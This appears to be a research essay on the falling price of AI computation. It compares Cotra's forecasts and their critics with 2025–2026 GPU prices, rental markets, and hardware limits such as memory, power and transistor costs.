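| H100, early 2023 | 1.5 | 4.6 years | 1.5 | 4.6 years |
| GB200, late 2024 | 3.2 | 2.7 years | 3.2 | 2.7 years |
| GB300, mid-2025 | 2.8 | 3.3 years | 4.3 | 2.4 years |
| Rubin, late 2026 | 3.5 | 3.5 years | 7.5 | 2.1 years |

Cotra's inference looked wrong in 2023 and reasonable by 2025. Barnett was right to call the A100 weak evidence for it in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, since the next chip suggested a much slower trend. But developers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers did get the rate Cotra expected. At 16 bits, the halving time is close to the 3.5 years Barnett had cited for the recent trend. 8-bit training is now common at the major AI companies, so the faster rate is more relevant to AI forecasts.

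The Rubin row relies on an estimated chip price, but comparing whole systems gives a similar result. Operations times bits per dollar rose about eightfold from an A100 server at list price to a Rubin rack at its estimated price. Large buyers probably paid less than list price in 2020, so the true gain was somewhat smaller.

She also expected specialised chips to bring a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years, a factor of two from 8-bit numbers and a factor of three from more efficient communication. The gain from 8-bit numbers arrived on time. The H100 made 8-bit training possible in 2022, and Epoch AI says major laboratories widely use the format for training.

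Cotra had put communication at 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, but the expected saving on it is much harder to find. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, memory costs $2,900 and the packaging that connects the dies and memory costs $1,100, together 62% of the total. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, account for less than 15%. These categories don't match Cotra's exactly, because the logic dies also contain circuits that move data, but most of the cost still comes from storing and moving data.

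Chips have instead become more specialised for short number formats than she expected. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas earlier chips were twice as fast. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from giving more of the chip to short numbers. So about three-quarters of the sixfold gain had appeared by 2026, almost all of it through 8-bit arithmetic.

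## Why did the cost of renting AI chips rise in 2026?

After falling for two years, rents rose in 2026 because demand for running AI models grew faster than cloud companies could install new chips. Short-term rents rose most because lenders preferred to finance chips that a large customer had already rented for five years, which left few for anyone else. At one set of prices from late November, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B200 bought fewer 16-bit operations than one spent on the four-year-old H100.

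### Which rent?

The same chip rents at several prices at once. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, publish high prices that they rarely change. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, charge much less. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the data company Silicon Data's price index, puts the mid-2026 price of an H100 at about $2.60 an hour from a neocloud and $7.40 from a large cloud company. Private contracts account for most rentals by value, and outsiders learn their prices only from surveys.

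Indices can therefore differ without any of them being wrong. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two figures from mid-October. An index of completed neocloud rentals, which gives more weight to larger ones, was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Anyone who treated the second figure as an update of the first would find a 29% rise within a week.

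Even two indices of short-term rents can move differently. In May, an H100 index from the trading platform Ornn climbed to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's index rose gently and ended at $2.64. The guide presents the smoother series as more accurate, but it was written to promote that series, and a steady index may also be slow to reflect a real shortage.

Changes in the chips on offer can distort an index too. Sarı (2026) reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median advertised rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. These are the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and the RTX 5090, and only the MI300X was widely available in 2024. Most of the rise may just reflect the arrival of more expensive chips.

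### The fall from 2023 to 2025

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* provides the longest record, with two price series for the H100. The first is a composite index that combines prices from many sellers and gives extra weight to the large cloud companies. The second is a survey of one-year contracts, with ranges that cover the middle half of reported prices.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
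|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From the shortage of late 2023 to October 2025, the composite index fell by 57% and the midpoint of the contract prices fell by 43%. Those declines correspond to halving times of about 1.6 and 2.5 years. A developer who kept renting the same model of chip thus saw the price of computation fall at roughly the rate Cotra had forecast, even without new designs.

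Sellers had plenty of idle chips in this period and competed to rent them out before Blackwell arrived. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the industry expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell, which computes more cheaply, spread through data centres.

### The rise of 2026

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its level of two years earlier. The composite index did not change. Sellers tend to leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods, so the shortage first appeared as a lack of available chips. By February, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out.

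Amazon raised its posted price for reserved machines with eight H200s by about 15% in January, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%* (2026). Silicon Data's founder said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen by 15% to 20% since January, after falling in 2025.

Ornn's index shows a much steeper rise for newer chips. The investor Tunguz reports that its B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that it had reached $6.75 by 7 September, almost three times the March price. The H200 rose from $2.03 to $4.56. The H100 was at $3.28, up 22% in a month, although it had moved between the mid-$2 range and the $3 range during those 30 days.

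Measuring from March may exaggerate the rise in the B200's rental price. Silicon Data's index shows the price flat in January and up 24% in March, which is a large increase but far less than a doubling in six weeks.

A single seller's list prices avoid some of these problems. The neocloud Nebius charged $2.95 for an H100 and $6.10 for a B300 in May, and from 1 October it charged $4.50 and $9.50. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, calculates rises of 53% and 56% in five months. These on-demand rates apply to only a small part of Nebius's business.

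The latest reports conflict. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rents for 28 November of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. All but the B300's had risen during the week. The article doesn't name its index, so these prices can't be treated as a continuation of Ornn's series. Two days later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that had built up in recent weeks. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some AI startups had rented more than they could use. Both accounts may be right, because private deals can weaken before published prices do, just as they had strengthened first in the winter.

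### Demand for running models

The best evidence that demand drove the rise is that prices and quantities went up together. A loss of supply would have left customers renting fewer chips at higher prices. Instead, companies were installing far more computing power than before, and NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its quarter ending in October, 110% more than a year earlier.

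The A100 followed the same pattern. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the number of A100s offered by the sellers Ornn tracks grew by 13% between March and September 2026, yet the share in use rose from 74% to 90% and the rent rose by 20%. Ornn thinks older chips remain useful for running freely downloadable models, but says its data do not prove that this use caused the price rise.

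SemiAnalysis attributes the demand for rentals to AI agents that work through many steps on their own, and to image and video generation. It estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. AI companies also renewed their contracts on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price.

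Tunguz adds that jumps in the B200's rental price coincided with major model releases. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because AI companies now release models so often that almost any jump will happen close to a release.

### Chips and memory

Supply grew more slowly than demand. SemiAnalysis reported in April that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. It blamed limited production of advanced chips at the manufacturer TSMC and a shortage of memory. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their parts costs, and some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new projects.

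Comparing rents for the H200 and H100 helps show how much memory matters, because the chips have the same arithmetic speed but the H200 has more and faster memory. The H200 rented for 39% more than the H100 on Ornn's index in September, and for 133% more in EconoTimes' figures for late November. Renters who were mainly short of arithmetic would have had little reason to pay such a premium. But TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists October prices from Nebius that put the H200 only 20% above the H100, so the case for memory as the main bottleneck depends on which prices one trusts.

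### Power and lending

Electricity bills cannot explain much of the rise. A megawatt of computing equipment running all year uses about $0.7 million of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, while renting it short-term in 2026 cost around $40 million a year. A lack of sites with enough power could still have limited supply, but Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, say that data-centre space was the main bottleneck in 2025 and eased considerably by early 2026, just when rents began to climb. They describe chip production as the next bottleneck, and finance as a major one by the middle of the year.

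Neoclouds borrow most of the money for their chips, and lenders generally wanted a customer contract of about five years, guaranteed by a large company with a good credit rating. A neocloud without one had to borrow at about 10% instead of 5.6%, which in SemiAnalysis' model cuts its profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Most neoclouds therefore looked for a few big customers. Startups that wanted chips for a year competed for the remaining chips, and some sellers demanded the whole year's rent in advance.

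This explains why contract length affected the price so much. In July, the newer GB300 rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but about $4.00 on a six-year contract at a fixed price. Nvidia has tried to widen the market by promising some neoclouds a minimum income on their chips, in return for a share of anything they earn above it. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating, and the neocloud can offer shorter contracts.

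SemiAnalysis advises lenders and sells them rental data, so it has a commercial reason to stress this bottleneck. Lending terms also explain the gap between short and long contracts better than they explain the general rise in rental prices, since lenders were just as cautious in 2025, when prices were falling.

### Operations per rented dollar

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A B200 can perform 2,250 trillion a second, or 3.24 × 10¹⁸ an hour at the same utilisation. The B200 is therefore cheaper per operation as long as its rent is less than about 2.3 times the H100's.

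On 7 September, Ornn's rental price was $3.28 an hour for the H100 and $6.75 for the B200, 2.1 times as much. At those prices, a dollar of rent bought 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations on the H100 and 4.8 × 10¹⁷ on the B200, so the newer chip was still cheaper per operation, but only by about a tenth.

The same index gives a very different result for early March, the available date closest to the start of the year. The table uses the H200 instead of the H100 for the spring because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

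| Date and prices | Older chip, operations per dollar | B200, operations per dollar | B200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March, Ornn | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ (H200) | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 |
| Late April, Ornn | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ (H200) | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 |
| 7 September, Ornn | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ (H100) | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| October, Nebius list prices | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ (H100) | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 |
| 28 November, EconoTimes | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ (H100) | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 |

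The H100 normally rents for less than the H200, so the B200's advantage over the H100 in March was probably somewhat below 2.0. But the H100 would have had to rent for less than $1.02 an hour to match the B200, and every H100 rent in these indices is far higher than that.

According to EconoTimes' figures, renters in November paid about 40% more per 16-bit operation for the newer chip, the B200. Its larger memory and support for 4-bit numbers may have justified the higher price. Measured by the cost of running a model, the B200 did better in September than the table suggests. Ornn calculated that a million tokens of output from a mid-sized model cost 16 cents on a B200 and 26 cents on an H100, with both chips fully used. For another model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, the older A100 was cheapest at 12 cents, although that comparison combines tests from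 different sources.

### A broken trend or a temporary shortage?

The forecasts concern the price of an operation on whatever chip is the best value, so a rise in one chip's rent is weak evidence that the steady fall in the cost of computation has ended. One-year H100 contracts had a midpoint of $2.40 in April 2026, up from $1.95 in the second quarter of 2025. But in March, while the H100's rent was rising, a developer who switched to a B200 got about twice as much computation for each dollar.

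Cotra started from a V100 at $1 an hour in 2020, which at 40% utilisation gives 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. From that starting point to the B200 in March 2026, the price of computation halved about every 1.9 years. The same calculation for September gives 4.2 years. A trend that changes this much in six months is a poor basis for a long forecast.

The other reading is that rents reflect a temporary shortage while the cost of producing computation continues to fall. Rents on long contracts support this reading, because they show what sellers will accept when they don't expect the shortage to last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares rents per megawatt of computing capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a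 year when spread over five years. Some of the gap between short and long contracts comes from timing, since Microsoft signed the cheapest five-year contract in late 2025, before the worst of the shortage. Still, the large profits on short contracts give companies a strong reason to build more capacity.

This reading is weakest in its claim that production costs fell. More expensive memory and servers raised the cost of new capacity in 2026. At 16 bits and its six-year price of $4.00, a GB300 performs 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, barely more than the 8.4 × 10¹⁷ from a one-year H100 contract in October 2025. The fall is much clearer for developers who use numbers with fewer than 16 bits.

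The two readings imply different prices in 2027. If the trend has broken, rents for existing chips will stay near their 2026 levels even as companies install large numbers of Rubin chips, and prices on five-year contracts will rise towards short-term prices. Nebius has said it could already sell all its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts, which fits this reading. If the shortage is temporary, short-term rents will fall towards long-term prices, older chips will lose value fastest, and the best available chip will again offer clearly more operations per dollar than its predecessor.

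Traders' expectations have shifted during the year. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some long contracts cost more than renting chips on demand, because companies were anxious to secure supply. By August, Ornn's estimated price for renting a B200 was 98% of the monthly rate for a one-year contract, but only 69% for a three-year contract. These prices imply that rents in the second and third years will average about 55% of the August level. If September's rent of $6.75 an hour fell by the same proportion, it would be roughly $3.70, or 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. On these estimates, most of the fall in rents would come after the summer of 2027, and even then a dollar would buy less computation on a B200 than it did in March 2026. The surplus that The Information described suggests that rents could fall sooner, but a few weeks of reports from brokers are weak evidence.

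The long contracts fit a temporary shortage better, and they matter most for forecasts of the largest training runs because AI companies rent most of their capacity for four or five years or buy their own chips. The short-term rents of 2026 therefore overstate what these companies paid for computation.

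## Will the fall in prices level off, as some forecasts said?

Prices had not levelled off by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar was growing by 49% a year. It also finds that Nvidia's GB300, which costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar. Forecasts of an end to the trend mostly concern the 2030s and later, so these figures don't disprove them. Memory has barely become cheaper, and the cost of making chips has recently fallen much more slowly than their price. Both are warning signs that the fall in prices could level off.

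### Where Cotra expected prices to stop

Cotra expected the price of computation to fall by about six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level and then level off. That fall would take 50 years if the price halved every 2.5 years. Her model caps computation at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which is seven orders of magnitude above her original starting figure and six above the corrected figure from 2022.

She had specific reasons for only part of this fall. The gains she itemised multiply to a factor of 144, and at her halving time prices would fall that far by about 2038. The remaining factor of roughly 7,000 had to come from improvements she could not itemise, possibly including hardware that doesn't use silicon transistors. Her ceiling is therefore more a guess about future inventions than a physical limit of present-day chips.

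### A model of the transistor limit

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate the limit for present-day chips in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that the number of cores and the process size explain almost all the differences in speed. Cores are the small units that calculate side by side. Process size is the figure in nanometres by which manufacturers name each generation of their technology. It no longer measures any real part of a transistor, but in their data it closely tracks the real dimensions.

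The first step is an equation that predicts a chip's 32-bit speed, leaving out tensor cores:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size).

Doubling the cores makes a chip about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. These effects are hard to separate because smaller transistors make room for more cores.

The second step extends both features into the future. Process size halved every 4.8 years and the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years. Together, these trends double the speed of an average GPU about every 2.4 years. The fastest GPUs improved more slowly, with speed doubling every 2.7 years, and the main forecast uses that rate.

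The third step adds two limits. The first is the size at which transistors stop shrinking, which the model draws at random, usually below 3 nanometres and never much below 0.7. Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given size holds a fixed number of them, so designers can add cores only by giving each core fewer transistors. The second limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. The smallest cores in the data had about 600,000 transistors, and those in chips used for AI had at least 2.4 million, so the model sets the minimum around these values.

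Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers run out of ways to add cores in 2033, after which speed stays flat. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI converts this into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. That figure is far too high because it is the output of a whole chip, not divided by the chip's price. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in three years. If the chip sells for $1,000, the plateau would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar. Counting 16-bit tensor cores would raise that roughly eightfold, but it would still be at least three orders of magnitude below Cotra's cap. Her corrected forecast reaches this range between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s.

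The trend has held so far. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits in January 2025, which is already above the lowest plateaus in the predicted range. Since the RTX 3090 of 2020, speed has doubled about every 2.8 years, close to the fitted trend. At the fitted pace, a card would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2034.

The height of the plateau is less certain than the range suggests. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the model to average GPUs, it predicted a plateau of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, beginning between 2032 and 2044. The physical limit should be the same for average GPUs and the fastest chips, so the difference between the two forecasts comes from the choice of trend line. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trusted the forecast for the fastest chips more.

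The model also leaves out three-dimensional chips, lower-precision number formats and specialised circuits. The last two accounted for much of the improvement in AI chips after 2020, and a plateau in ordinary 32-bit speed would not have stopped those gains. But the model could also overestimate progress, because it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they reach the limit, and rising research costs could slow that shrinking earlier.

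### Barnett's objection and the cost of factories

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips neared physical limits, rather than at the faster rate Cotra forecast. He argued that the most extreme milestones in her report depend on that faster rate. Under her own conservative assumptions, developers would not come close to affording a rerun of evolution by 2100.

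So far prices have fallen faster than he expected, but his objection was to a 50-year trend, and only six years have passed. He also complained that Cotra should have given a range of halving times. One reader replied that a wider range makes very early dates for transformative AI more likely as well as very late ones.

Another commenter, who worked in or near the chip industry, gave an economic reason for a slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 opened in 2020 and cost $17 billion, and world output that year was about $85 trillion. At those rates, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. With a slower doubling time of 5.5 years for factory costs, which the commenter also cited, that would happen around 2107.

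The obvious reply is that new factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories if necessary. The commenter thought smaller factories would be expensive because companies already choose the size that gives the most output per dollar, and some equipment cannot be scaled down. The most advanced chip-printing machines, which cost about €150 million each in 2021, make their light by hitting drops of tin with a laser, and a weaker laser would produce no usable light.

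Factory costs seem to have risen more slowly than Rock's law implies. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the cost of a leading factory at $15 billion to $20 billion, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a budget of over $65 billion for TSMC's three Arizona factories, or about $22 billion each. If costs had doubled every four years from Fab 18, as Rock's law predicts, a factory would have cost $34 billion by 2024. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size, but it makes an early economic limit less likely.

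### Does the forecast just assume Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the conclusions of Cotra's complicated report depend mainly on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The estimates from biology then matter much less than they appear to.

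Nostalgebraist supported this by changing how far prices fall in Cotra's model before they stop:

| Total fall in the price of computation | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold, Cotra's assumption | 78% |

More than half of the 78% therefore depends on cheaper hardware. But the model does more than restate Moore's law, as the 34% in the first row shows. Higher spending and better methods still matter when hardware prices stand still, and Cotra gives some probability to training requirements that developers could soon afford.

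Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting Earth first. He argued that if hardware keeps improving, Cotra's model is still useful because it estimates when there will be enough computation for transformative AI. He added that AI now seems likely to reach that threshold before Moore's law fails, in which case the objection would not matter much.

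The meteor comparison is too generous to Cotra. Few people expect a meteor this century, but in the industry roadmap that Epoch AI quotes, chip features stop shrinking around 2028. Alexander's point about timing is stronger. If prices stopped falling in 2033, a dollar in 2050 would buy about 1/110 as much computation as in Cotra's forecast, but the forecast for earlier years would not change. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore weakens Cotra's probabilities for 2100 far more than those for 2035. Alexander's reply works only if AI arrives early, which is still a forecast.

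Alexander also credited Nostalgebraist with a broader point, that a seemingly complicated model can hinge on one or two roughly guessed inputs.

### The cost of a transistor

For decades, finer manufacturing made each transistor cheaper. *Photons = Tokens* claims that below 3 nanometres each further doubling costs more per transistor than the last, but gives no supporting price data.

There is better evidence that finer manufacturing now helps some parts of a chip much more than others. According to *Exstill* (2026), the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between an older and a newer process, while the energy needed to read a small block of on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. At 7 nanometres, a square millimetre held about a fifth of the on-chip memory that ideal shrinking from 65 nanometres would have given. The step to 5 nanometres raised memory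 per square millimetre by an estimated 13%. These figures measure energy and space, so they are only indirect evidence about manufacturers' prices.

Transistor costs have not yet slowed the fall in prices, partly because they are a small share of what buyers pay. Doubling the cost of the B200's logic dies would add less than $1,000 to the cost of a chip that sells for about $35,000.

More worryingly, total production cost per unit of 16-bit speed fell only 15% from the H100 to the B200, which came roughly two years later. At that rate, it would take over eight years to halve. One generation is thin evidence, but it suggests that the fall in production costs can slow before the fall in prices does.

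### Shorter numbers

Shorter numbers are still making chips faster, since Rubin's largest gains came at 8 and 4 bits, but they cannot keep helping for long. If each halving in length doubled the speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips at most four times as fast, equal to five years of progress at Cotra's rate. Developers might not be able to train good models with numbers that short.

Nvidia gave more of the chip to short-number arithmetic with Rubin, but this approach also helps only until there is little else left to remove. Price-performance would then depend on progress that also speeds up 16-bit arithmetic, and that progress has been slower since the A100.

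### Memory

Memory has already slowed gains in price-performance for work that spends most of its time moving data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPUs of each year, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.3 years and memory bandwidth every 2.7 years. Bandwidth per dollar grew by 5.6% a year, a rate at which the price of bandwidth takes almost 13 years to halve.

The underlying problem is the memory itself. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, used for a chip's main memory, has been flat for over a decade. Newer manufacturing processes make each memory cell smaller but no cheaper, because its tall, narrow capacitor is expensive to etch. SRAM, the faster memory on the chip itself, has stopped shrinking because very small transistors vary too much to hold a signal reliably.

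Bandwidth rose anyway because manufacturers began stacking memory dies and placing them next to the processor. *Exstill* attributes the gain to this packaging rather than to finer manufacturing, and notes that the B300 already uses it.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth can narrow from one chip to the next. At 16 bits, the V100 could perform about 140 operations for each byte it read from memory, and the GB200 about 310. The figure fell to about 210 with Rubin, because Nvidia increased bandwidth more than 16-bit speed. At 8 bits the gap still grew, from about 625 operations per byte on the GB200 to 910 on Rubin.

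Training a large model reuses each number it reads from memory many times, so slow memory limits training less than it limits text generation. But the price of memory affects every buyer. Memory accounts for about 45% of the B200's production cost, so even if everything else in the chip became free, that cost would fall by only a little more than half.

### Power

Higher power use has not slowed improvements in price-performance so far. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the fastest data-centre GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, but speed grew so much more that performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar. A GB300 drawing 1,400 watts all year uses about $1,000 of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of its $42,000 price.

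Cooling may become a tighter limit. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) says that processors made at 3 and 2 nanometres seem to be near a thermal limit. It suggests that chips below 2 nanometres would have to stay under about 80°C to deliver more computation per watt. This is a side comment in a paper about data centres in space, so it deserves little weight.

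Electricity matters much more to a 50-year forecast. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity runs a GB300 for about nine hours. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs 3.2 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations in that time. Even if the chip were free, a dollar could buy no more than that. Cotra's corrected forecast passes this level in 2033, and her cap is about 30,000 times higher than this level. Reaching the cap would require far better energy efficiency or much cheaper electricity.

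Energy efficiency is improving, but more slowly than it once did. The energy needed for a 16-bit operation halved about every three years from the V100 to the GB200. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 1.6 years for the fastest chips since 2007, but their trend includes the one-time jump from tensor cores.

### Stacking and new materials

Designers could also put several layers of transistors on one chip. The industry commenter on Barnett's post doubted that this would make computation much cheaper, because each extra layer needs more passes through the manufacturing equipment. Each pass takes machine time and can introduce a defect. If each pass ruins 1% of chips, 90% survive ten passes but only 37% survive a hundred. Manufacturers already stack flash memory this way, but its layers are far more regular than a processor's.

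New materials might replace silicon, and the industry's 2022 roadmap named very thin sheets and carbon nanotubes as the main candidates. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* argues that nanotubes meet the technical requirements, including low enough manufacturing temperatures. Meeting those requirements is still far from producing nanotubes cheaply in bulk.

Processors made from sheet materials are at an even earlier stage. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) compares their transistor counts with that of the Intel 4004, one of the first commercial microprocessors. On a trend of doubling every two years, such a chip should have had about 1,840 transistors in 2025 and would reach the A100's 54 billion around 2075. Engineers can borrow methods from silicon and may catch up faster, but Cotra's forecast would depend on gains from new hardware by about 2038, when the gains she itemised run out.

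## How do the forecasts for 2025 compare with what happened?

Cotra's original figures came very close to the size of the largest training run of 2025, but only because two errors cancelled. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run from that year trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the best available estimate, xAI spent well under half of Cotra's $1 billion and got about three times as much computation per dollar as she expected.

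| | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | FLOP in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra, corrected in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Superforecasters 2022, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | $35 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | $395 million | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The Grok 4 row is based on Epoch AI's estimate that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so this cost is $395 million in the 2020 dollars Cotra used.

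### What a dollar bought in 2025

The answer depends on the chip, whether the developer rents or owns it, and which costs are included. The calculations here assume 16-bit speeds, 40% utilisation and, for owned chips, four years of continuous use.

On those assumptions, an H100 performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. One-year contracts cost about $2 an hour in the spring of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply the same rate. A dollar of rent bought 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per 2020 dollar. An owned H100 performs 5 × 10²² FLOP in four years. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar.

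That second figure covers only the chip, not the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100. Electricity adds much less. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of H100 time. At that rate, and at $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 for four years costs around $3,500. The data centre and electricity together cost roughly twice the price of an H100, so the table below doubles the chip price for both chips. The doubling is less certain for the GB200, and New Carlisle is an imperfect guide because it uses Amazon's own chips.

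GB200 rental prices from 2025 are also hard to determine, so the table uses two prices from 2026: Ornn's March price of $2.31 an hour for the closely related B200, and $4.00 an hour for a GB300 on a six-year contract.

| Chip and method | Price | FLOP per 2020 dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100, rented at mostly posted prices | $3.34 an hour | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, rented on a one-year contract | $2.00 an hour | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
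| H100, owned, all costs | $52,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, owned, chip only | $26,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, rented | $4.00 to $2.31 an hour | 1.1–1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, owned, all costs | $74,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, owned, chip only | $37,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Cotra's original forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷ is lower than the value in every row, and her corrected forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ is higher than all but the last. Nobody can train a model on a bare chip, so I exclude the chip-only rows, which leaves a range of about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸. Against that range, the original forecast was 1.3 to 5 times too low, and the corrected one was 1.8 to 7 times too high.

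The superforecasters were asked about the retail price of a processor, so the fairer comparison for their forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷ is with the chip-only rows, which are at least three times higher. The forecast was for the end of 2024, but one year explains little of the gap. The forecast falls between the two figures based on H100 rental prices, but that comparison makes it look more accurate.

Training at 8 bits could double the FLOP per dollar for a company that owned GB200s, to about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ with all costs included. Cotra's corrected figure, which allowed for 8-bit arithmetic, is therefore a fair description of the best price available late in 2025, though the estimate for Grok 4 is in hours of the older H100. Her figure would be less accurate if owners replaced their chips after two years, because the FLOP per dollar for owned chips would fall by almost half.

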